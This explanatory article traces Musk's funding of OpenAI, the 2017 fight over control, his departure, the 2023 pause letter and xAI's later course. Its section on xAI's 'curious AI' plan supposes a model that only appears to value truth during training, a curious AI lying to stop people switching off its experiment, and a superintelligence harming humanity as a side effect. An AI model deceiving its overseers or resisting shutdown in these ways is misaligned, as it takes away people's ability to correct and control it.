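OpenAI also drew far more money into the field. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and Musk incorporated xAI that March. This is unlikely to have made developers less hurried. But any estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI development is a guess, because nobody can know how those years would have gone without it, and Google might have released a popular chatbot a little later anyway.

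The dispute over openness has moved to other companies, because OpenAI did become less open, much as Sutskever had said it would. Some developers now publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run the models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Alexander's later blog, describes the fear that anyone could use such a model to hack any website. Supporters reply that criminals will get these models anyway and that everyone else needs them for defence. Levy's question about Dr. Evil raised the same issue. The danger from Dr. Amoral is harder to assess, because AI has so far improved through a long series of models rather than in one sudden jump. That counts a little against Alexander's picture, but a jump could still come later.

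### How much money arrived

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

OpenAI announced in December that its donors had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In a filing asking the court to decide Musk's claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) reported from its tax filings that it received $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, about 13% of the announced sum. Musk's promise had no schedule, and OpenAI says it did not ask him for money after he left the board in February 2018. But he stopped his largest payments in 2017 and never came close to covering the difference.

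The most reliable figures for his own giving come from the judge in his lawsuit, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In January 2026, her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* listed them among the facts that neither side disputed.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Commitments from all donors, announced in December 2015 |
| $133.2 million | Donations OpenAI received from everyone, 2016 to 2020 |
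| About $38 million | Musk's donations, 2016 to 2020 |
| $12.7 million | The part of Musk's donations that paid for office space, September 2016 to September 2020 |
| About $25.3 million | The rest of Musk's donations |

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017". He cannot have given that much in every quarter of both years, because eight payments would total $40 million, more than he gave in all. Excluding rent, he gave $25.3 million, or about five quarterly payments. According to OpenAI, he had stopped by August 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, then helped pay for salaries and operations.

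Musk kept paying the rent, which averaged about $260,000 a month over the four years. He paid just under $10 million of it after he resigned from the board, which was roughly a quarter of all he gave. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, eighteen months after OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary.

Musk has given higher figures. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, and his first complaint against OpenAI, filed in February 2024, put the sum at more than $44 million. Neither side seems to have explained publicly why the complaint's figure is about $6 million higher than the judge's. Musk also gave OpenAI Tesla cars, which went to four employees as bonuses, but four cars would account for only a small part of the difference.

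OpenAI said that Musk gave "less than $45M", which fits either figure, and that other donors gave more than $90 million. If that statement covers the same gifts as the $133.2 million total, Musk gave less than $43.2 million, which fits the judge's figure but not Musk's. The lower figure is better to use because Musk's lawyers did not dispute it. It is nearly four times his pledge to FLI and more than a quarter of the donations OpenAI received over those years.

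### The route and the conditions

All of this cash reached OpenAI through intermediaries. OpenAI did not yet have its own tax exemption when Musk began giving, so it told him to donate through YC.org, an existing charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, accepting donations for the new project and passing them on. Musk later used donor-advised funds at the investment companies Vanguard and Fidelity. He had formally given up control of the money, but YC.org and the funds followed his wishes, and neither side found a case in which they had failed to pass his money on.

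Musk testified that he had attached two conditions to his gifts: OpenAI would be open source, and it would remain a nonprofit. The certificate that OpenAI filed when it was founded contained similar terms. It stated that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The certificate described the purposes of the whole organisation and did not mention Musk's donations. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the promise to seek to "open source" its technology with one to seek to "distribute" it, and Musk went on paying the rent for another five months.

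Musk set his clearest written condition on 20 September 2017, in the middle of the dispute over control. He told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. By then Musk had already made his quarterly payments, so the condition could apply to little more than the remaining rent.

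OpenAI argued that Musk had attached no conditions. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and it said he had access to them and did not object. Its 2016 application for tax exemption also disclosed no agreement with him. Gonzalez Rogers still found "some factual support" for Musk's version and left the question for trial, along with whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. Neither her order nor the public version of OpenAI's filing cites a signed gift agreement containing the two conditions, though Musk's smaller gift to FLI had come with more precise terms.

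## Why did Musk leave OpenAI?

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, after eight months of argument about how to pay for AGI and who would control it. His co-founders had refused him control of a planned for-profit company and did not want to join Tesla, and he had decided that OpenAI could not raise enough money to catch Google. The public explanation was a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. That conflict was real, but he had stayed on the board despite it for months.

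### The cost of computing power

In June 2017 Sutskever began sending Musk fortnightly updates, which OpenAI later published. He explained that academic labs could once compete with Google, because a bigger cluster of computers let Google run more experiments but not larger ones. Researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI, so a serious competitor now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk answered that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

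A month later Sutskever estimated that OpenAI, which had 600 GPUs, needed 5,000. This would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's spending would have to rise steeply every year, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. Ten billion dollars is 75 times what OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020.

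The founders were soon discussing a for-profit company, and Musk took part from the start. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk that day. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit business that also made hardware, and at some unknown date become a government project.

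On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

### What Musk asked for

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. They considered creating a for-profit subsidiary, combining with Tesla and selling a new cryptocurrency, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on Brockman's testimony at the 2026 trial. One proposal from Brockman and Sutskever would have given Musk a bare majority of a new company and the two of them 11% each, Local News Matters reported. Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%.

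His co-founders say he wanted the money for Mars. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a blog post about the lawsuit, OpenAI recalled him saying he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city there.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email on 13 September. The first investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed them, "we should probably lose". In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI's summary quoted the words about initial control but left out "but this will change quickly", which appeared only in the full email printed below.

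Under the plan, a new member could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked a new member, so his control would have shrunk only with his consent.

He also wanted to be chief executive. According to his co-founders, he said everyone needed to know he was in charge, although he also said he hated being a chief executive and would much rather not be one. In testimony quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalled Musk saying tentatively of control over the company, "maybe I should pass it to my children".

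On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI regards this as proof that Musk wanted a for-profit company, and the registration is hard to explain any other way.

The talks had already become heated. Brockman told the jury that at a meeting in August, Musk was so angry about control and equity that he stormed around the table. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Musk also tore a painting off the wall and left, threatening to withhold funding.

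### The break on 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on 20 September they sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which said they had made a mistake. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he now intended. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

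They also saw a conflict between his roles. They expected that if OpenAI bought Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips, the purchase would go through Tesla, but Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns and OpenAI had no such duty.

They were nearly as hard on Altman in their email. They said they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They also criticised themselves for letting the thought of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and for failing to push Musk on control because their own equity seemed good enough.

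Musk replied nine minutes later with his threat to stop funding OpenAI. He wrote that his co-founders could either leave and do something on their own or commit to the nonprofit. Otherwise, he was a "fool" paying for them to create a start-up. In a second message, he said the terms they had been discussing were "no longer on the table".

Altman and Brockman quickly reassured Musk. Altman wrote back in favour of the nonprofit, and told Zilis he was happy to keep it and continue supporting it. Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure".

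But Musk wanted more than expressions of support. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that a commitment would mean giving Musk two more board seats and promising not to leave for a set period or recruit OpenAI's staff afterwards. Brockman testified that the period was two years. Zilis confirmed under cross-examination that they never agreed. Musk did not restart his quarterly donations, which Brockman believed he had stopped to put pressure on the others.

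### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept a journal, with about a hundred typed pages covering those six weeks. Musk's lawyers obtained it before the trial and built much of their case on it. Brockman called it "stream of thought" and said it contained contradictory statements, which is a reason to be careful with any single line.

Some entries in Greg Brockman's diary look bad for him. In September 2017 he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the jury he had meant that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI's for-profit company was worth close to $30 billion, and he had put in no money to get it.

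Brockman's entries for 6 November are more damaging, because he and Altman had by then reassured Musk about the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", the founders' term for a public benefit corporation, and that "the true answer is that we want him [Musk] out". He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without a nasty fight. If it did, he wrote, Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

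OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, some of which change the meaning of the lines Musk's lawyers had quoted. The lawyers had quoted Brockman writing that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". In the next lines, Brockman planned to say instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went, so he was deciding not to make a promise he might break. He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", another line the lawyers quoted, as a reason against converting without Musk, after a meeting he thought had gone as well as it could.

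In the longer extracts, Brockman also worried that Musk would start a competitor and that OpenAI's strong position could "all go away very quickly". Brockman ranked three options: a for-profit with a suitable control structure, a nonprofit with plenty of money, and quitting to start again. He preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. Sutskever felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to persuade him to stay.

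The notes suggest that Musk lacked important information, though they do not record a settled plan to deceive him. In September Brockman had told Musk that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, but by 6 November Brockman knew that he would rather have a for-profit. OpenAI says that this preference "was not a secret" and that Musk and his staff knew of it, but its post quotes no message from that autumn in which anyone told Musk.

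### The Tesla proposal and the resignation

According to OpenAI, within weeks of setting his conditions, Musk said it was lucky that the for-profit plan had fallen through, because the company could never have raised enough money. He argued that OpenAI should instead merge into Tesla, which would immediately give it a $1 billion budget. Around the end of 2017, he also considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board. Zilis testified that the idea was "on the table" for a time, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

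Musk's co-founders did not want to work at Tesla and tried to find more donors. According to Brockman's notes of the November meeting, Musk said that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the figure of $10 billion. But he told them to go ahead, and offered to accept a lesser title himself if a grander one would attract a donor. The offer suggests that he did not care only about being in charge, though he made it after he had given up on the for-profit company.

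OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On 31 January he rejected it, writing that it would make OpenAI lose its credibility. He said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and called its board "very weak". He said that unless things changed, his involvement would drop to nearly nothing.

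In that email, Musk named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI funded by donations and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and said that both might happen at once. OpenAI, however, summarises the email as a warning that it would fail "unless we merged into Tesla". The proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" refers to a merger more directly. Gonzalez Rogers attributed those words to Musk in her order, while other accounts attribute them to Karpathy, whose bleak view of OpenAI's finances Musk had endorsed.

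Brockman replied the same evening that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also said that the people he had met had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments", and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Musk, an experienced businessman, could have guessed from this that OpenAI was moving toward a for-profit, but Brockman did not tell him that he preferred one.

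Musk resigned three weeks later. According to OpenAI, he held a farewell meeting with the staff, where he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. Brockman called it the "end of an era" and said he mainly felt relief. In its 2026 post, OpenAI also says that Musk gave it a 0% chance of success without billions of dollars. He wrote something close to that, but in December 2018, ten months after he left.

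### The two accounts compared

Musk says his co-founders misled him into paying for a start-up, while OpenAI says he wanted control and left when he could not have it. Many of the underlying facts are undisputed, and the judge listed several of them before the trial.

| Issue | Musk's account | OpenAI's account | Agreed or documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit plans | He insisted that OpenAI stay philanthropic | He agreed in summer 2017 that a for-profit was the next step | Donations could not pay for AGI, and all four founders discussed other structures |
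| Control | His initial control would soon shrink | He demanded absolute control | He asked for four board seats to his co-founders' three |
| The ultimatum | He refused to be a "fool" who funded a start-up | He used his donations as pressure | He wrote on 20 September that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment |
| The reassurances | His co-founders hid their wish for a for-profit without him | They never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and never accepted his conditions | Altman and Brockman said they wanted to keep the nonprofit; Brockman wrote the notes |
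| The departure | He had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman | He could not get control and expected OpenAI to fail | He resigned on 20 February 2018 and agreed to keep donating and advising |

One of the main quotations in Musk's case is misleading. His lawyers argued that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor", and Gonzalez Rogers included the point in her account of the facts. The phrase comes from notes of a September 2017 call. In the full passage, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders. He did say that the nonprofit should continue to exist "in some form".

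The documents support OpenAI's account up to 20 September. Musk supported a for-profit company, registered one and asked for initial control of it. His case is stronger for the following months, because he demanded a commitment to the nonprofit, heard supportive words about it and wasn't told how Brockman really felt. But Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Any deception that autumn also came after most of Musk's donations.

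Electrek concludes from the trial that Musk left "because he couldn't be in charge". That is a better explanation for the failure of the for-profit talks in September than for his resignation in February. By then he had withdrawn his demand to run a new company, and he was complaining mostly about money and Google. He might well have stayed if he had controlled OpenAI, but he also seems to have believed it was going to lose.

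### Was the conflict with Tesla genuine?

Tesla and OpenAI were competing for the same few researchers, and Musk had duties to both. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and Scott Gray spent significant time on it. So a charity's staff were working on a product made by its co-chair's company. OpenAI does not say whether Tesla paid for their time.

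Karpathy then left OpenAI in June 2017 to run Tesla's AI work. Musk testified that Karpathy was already planning to leave. Brockman said Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession". Both accounts may be true, since Musk could have recruited someone who was already thinking of leaving. Musk expected people at OpenAI to be angry. He wrote to a Tesla vice-president that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", but that it had to be done.

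At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees besides Karpathy for Tesla. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) also describes messages that appeared to show Musk trying to recruit OpenAI staff while he was still on its board.

The official reason for Musk's departure, a conflict of interest with Tesla, was therefore accurate but incomplete. A director who plans to build AGI at another company ought to resign. But Musk had hired Karpathy eight months earlier without resigning, and for much of that time he had tried to remove the conflict by bringing OpenAI into Tesla. The conflict became a reason to leave once he had chosen Tesla, but it does not explain that choice.

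### What ties remained

Musk agreed to "continue to donate and advise", and he kept paying OpenAI's rent. OpenAI also kept him informed about its work. In December 2018, Altman sent him an update on its plans for robotics and language models and on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware in person because he preferred not to write about either in an email. By then, Musk had told OpenAI's staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

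His closest link to OpenAI was Shivon Zilis. She had turned down an offer to be its chief operating officer and advised it unpaid for ten hours a week. She met Musk there and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Because Musk was hard to reach, Brockman and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon".

When Musk left, Zilis asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or start to distance herself from the other founders. He told her to stay close. She testified that she sometimes told him and Sam Teller, another of his employees, what was happening at OpenAI (Local News Matters, 2026).

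Altman later invited her to join OpenAI's board, where she served from 2020 to 2023. She had twins with Musk by IVF in 2021, and they agreed not to disclose that he was the father. She told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board considered her position and let her stay. She and Musk now have four children, and she told the court that they live together when travelling and when he is in Austin, according to Fortune (2026).

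Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was a director. That is hard to check because they were close and could talk in private. The request to keep information flowing came before she joined the board. But OPB describes messages that appeared to show her keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left. It does not make clear whether any of those messages date from her time as a director.

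Zilis had a conflict of interest regardless of what she told Musk. As a director, she owed loyalty to OpenAI, but she also worked for Musk, a former co-chair who had said he would build AGI elsewhere. For part of her term, the other directors did not know that he was the father of her children.

Still, she did not simply act for Musk on the board. She voted in 2023 for the $10 billion Microsoft deal that he later described as the moment his co-founders "stole the charity". OpenAI says she also helped it "navigate Elon's moods". She left the board in 2023, as Musk was preparing to launch xAI.

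## Why did Musk call for a pause while starting a rival company?

Musk said in 2023 that he would have paused the most advanced AI if he could. He did not expect anyone to agree to a pause, and he did not want to leave AGI to OpenAI and Google. He had begun preparing a competitor before the pause letter came out, so the letter's failure cannot be why he started xAI.

### Spring 2023 by date

| Date in 2023 | Event |
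|---|---|
| February | The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk had approached researchers about a new laboratory |
| 9 March | Musk incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model |
| 29 March | News of FLI's pause letter spread, with Musk among the signatories |
| 14 April | Reporters found the Nevada filing |
| 17 April | Musk described a project called "TruthGPT" on Fox News |
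| 12 July | Musk announced xAI |
| November | xAI began offering Grok to users of X |

Musk formed X.AI with Jared Birchall, who had registered a for-profit company for him during the 2017 OpenAI negotiations. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's online business portal, gives the formation date as 9 March. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, Musk was the only director, Birchall was the secretary, and the company could issue 100 million shares.

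Within three weeks Musk had signed FLI's letter, which listed him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. According to Gulf News, his recruiting had first been reported in February. But the company itself became public only in mid-April, more than two weeks after the public argument about the letter began.

Musk had also bought thousands of GPUs for a generative AI project, according to a Business Insider report that The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) cited a few days later. It is unclear whether he ordered them before or after he signed the call for a pause. OpenAI had managed with 600 GPUs in 2017, so this was a substantial purchase for an unannounced company.

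### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

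The letter also had a longer list of requests for governments, including liability rules for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research and new regulators that dealt only with AI (Fortune, 2023).

To support its case, FLI cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. FLI wrote in the letter that it agreed and that "that point is now."

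Two days after the letter made the news, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). The institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market. It described the target as models "larger than GPT-4", which would have been hard to check because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to FLI. In May, Google said it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

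The letter did better at getting attention. It eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, and governments spent much more time on AI safety that year. In November, the British government held an international summit on the subject, which Musk attended. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed many people.

### Was it a way to slow competitors?

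Suspicion about Musk's motives arose as soon as reporters found the filing for X.AI. *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, an AFP report published by eNCA, pointed out that Musk had founded the company in the weeks before he signed the call for a pause.

A pause on FLI's terms would have helped Musk. X.AI had no model, so it could have spent the six months hiring researchers, installing chips and training anything up to GPT-4's level without breaking the rules. OpenAI and Google, which were ahead, would have had to stop training more powerful models. Whatever his motive was, Musk had a conflict of interest when he signed, and readers could not tell from how the letter listed him.

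The letter itself is much harder to explain as a competitor's move. FLI wrote and organised it, and there is no evidence that Musk commissioned it or helped write it. His $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 gave critics a reason to ask whether he was behind it, but FLI was already working on the dangers of advanced AI before then.

Many of the other signatories had nothing to gain from X.AI. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. His institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Several DeepMind researchers also signed, although a pause would have held up their employer. But Musk was not the only signatory who stood to gain if the leaders stopped, since the head of Stability AI, another company that made generative models, signed too.

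Musk also did not seem to expect the call for a pause to work. He wrote on Twitter that the leading AGI developers would not heed the warning, but that at least it had been said. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had signed the letter to urge caution and because it seemed like a good idea.

That testimony is self-serving, and the letter could still be useful to Musk even if it had no chance of bringing about a pause. He gave up nothing by signing, and the letter let him attack OpenAI as reckless while he prepared to compete with it. But this could explain only why he signed. The other signatories would probably have asked for the same pause without him, though with less press coverage, and his involvement made the request easier to dismiss.

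### His case for a third option

Musk gave his reasons in two conversations. In the first, with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company allied with Microsoft, and that Google did not take safety seriously enough. He said he would try to create a "third option", though he was starting late. In the second, an audio discussion on Twitter two days after he announced xAI, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

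This repeats the 2015 argument for founding OpenAI. By 2023 Musk had come to see OpenAI, which he and Altman had created, as part of the problem, and he proposed to solve it by starting another lab.

Musk's experience with OpenAI is not an encouraging sign for xAI. OpenAI was supposed to be the careful alternative, and within eight years he was calling it dangerous. Musk could answer that OpenAI went wrong because he lost influence over it, and that he was in charge at xAI. Being in charge removes the risk of losing influence, but it brings back the concern Brockman and Sutskever raised in 2017, that he might end up with sole control of AGI.

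Whether a pause is realistic depends partly on how many developers are racing and on whether each believes the others would stop. A new company with thousands of GPUs makes a pause a little harder to arrange. X.AI had little effect in March 2023 because it had hardly any staff, but its effect was no longer small by the time Musk had built some of the world's largest data centres.

### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

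Musk also claimed that xAI would build a safer kind of AI. He told Carlson that TruthGPT would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe, and that it would be unlikely to destroy people because they are an interesting part of the universe. In July he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious", and that Mars was much less interesting than an Earth with people on it.

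He preferred this to teaching an AI moral rules. He argued that a system trained to play a good character also learns what the opposite character would be like, and might switch to it.

For the plan to work, xAI would first have to make a system that really wants to understand the universe. Developers train a modern AI model on text and reward some of its answers rather than writing a goal into it, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. A model that gives true answers in training may have learned to value truth, or only to say what its trainers approve of, and the two could lead to different behaviour once the model is strong enough to ignore the trainers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made this their main objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They wrote that nobody knows how to engineer an exact desire into an AI, so it hardly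 matters which desire Musk picks.

Even if xAI managed it, the AI would have to find people more interesting than whatever it could make from the same matter and energy. Humanity is easily more interesting than the bare planets Musk compared it with, but a superintelligence would have other choices. It might learn more by turning the Earth into telescopes, particle accelerators or computers than by leaving cities and farms where they are. Yudkowsky and Soares made a version of Bostrom's paperclip argument, with knowledge in place of paperclips. They argued that people are not the most efficient way to produce knowledge about the universe, so a truth-seeking AI would probably kill humanity as a side effect.

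Even an AI fascinated by people might treat them badly. Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, replied to Musk in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI could keep a small sample of people, experiment on them or run simulations of them. It could also lose interest in people once it had learned enough about them.

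Musk's own comparison has the same weakness. He told Carlson that people could hunt down every chimpanzee but don't, because they are glad that chimpanzees exist and want to protect their habitats. But chimpanzees are endangered, mostly because people hunt them and clear their forests for other purposes. People also kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades because they found them interesting.

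The idea has some merit. Most goals that an AI might acquire by accident would give it no reason to keep people alive, while curiosity would give it a weak one. An AI that reported its findings honestly would also be easier to supervise. Alexander liked the aim of not building one group's morality into a machine. But honesty towards users and curiosity about the universe are different traits, and a very curious AI might lie to people who tried to switch off its experiment.

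Musk has since moved towards his critics on this. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said people should make sure AI has the right values, cares about them and wants them to be happy and flourish, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. This suggests that an AI's interest in people would not be enough to make it safe.

### Who owns and controls xAI

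xAI began with a public purpose in its legal form. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported that Musk had organised it as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. Its stated aim was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as The Decoder quoted it. State law required an assessment of its progress every year, and a published report.

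xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on state records that CNBC found. Musk was then suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. The change probably made little practical difference, because usually only shareholders and directors can enforce a benefit corporation's purpose, and Musk controlled the company. But it ended xAI's duty to publish a yearly report, one of the few things outsiders could have used to judge him. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation about seventeen months later.

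In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk controlled both companies. The purchase put xAI's chatbot, the social network that distributes it and the posts used to train it in one company.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public within months. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), Musk said he took the company public partly to let ordinary people own a piece of it, because a private company could have only a few thousand shareholders. A share offering also raises money, and AI data centres are enormously expensive.

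Other SpaceX shareholders have little say in the company. While it was private, its filings with the US communications regulator showed that Musk held about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes, and he kept a majority of the votes after the offering. Musk would therefore decide whether SpaceXAI, as the business has been called since July, slowed down for safety, though other shareholders would bear much of the cost.

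SpaceX also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the capacity of Colossus 1, the first of xAI's large data centres in Memphis. Musk therefore now has a financial interest in Anthropic's growth as well as a competitive reason to want it held back.

### From "enjoy the ride" to "Dario is right"

In October 2025 FLI published another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed again, but Musk was not among the signatories FLI announced and does not appear to have endorsed it since. Signing would have committed him to stop work his own company was doing.

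By July 2026, Musk sounded less interested in stopping than he had in 2023. He told The Economist that he saw no way to halt the momentum of AI and robotics, and that his philosophy was to enjoy the ride. "You can just sort of be sad about it or join the club," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). He also said he sometimes thought that people perhaps should not press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely result of continuing was abundance for everyone.

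The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk of his estimate that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of going catastrophically wrong, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding. IT之家 reports that he said yes, but added that if nothing could be done about the danger, the only option was to make a bad outcome less likely. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a rocket passenger, accepts the risk on everyone's behalf.

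As precautions, Musk proposed that the heads of the leading companies talk every few weeks and that competitors have a week or two to examine each new model before its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted the government to step in only if a company ignored a problem that someone had flagged. He doubted that officials understood the technology well enough to judge a release. In 2014 he had wanted national and perhaps international regulators to oversee AI.

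Six other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already shared information about threats through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. xAI was not a member. Musk's plan went further than the forum, whose members did not show one another unreleased models. Still, joining the forum would have been an easy first step.

Seven weeks later he endorsed a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that developers must pace their work on the most capable models or risk disaster. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, new regulation and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. About an hour later Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman and Hassabis agreed with Amodei the same day.

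Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk's post shocked people in the industry because he had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls for a slowdown. This is true of the recent calls, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. He wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time."

It is less clear what Musk had agreed to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, according to Huamani's survey of the executives' positions, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), but the survey records no such promise from Musk. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, while SpaceX had already gone public.

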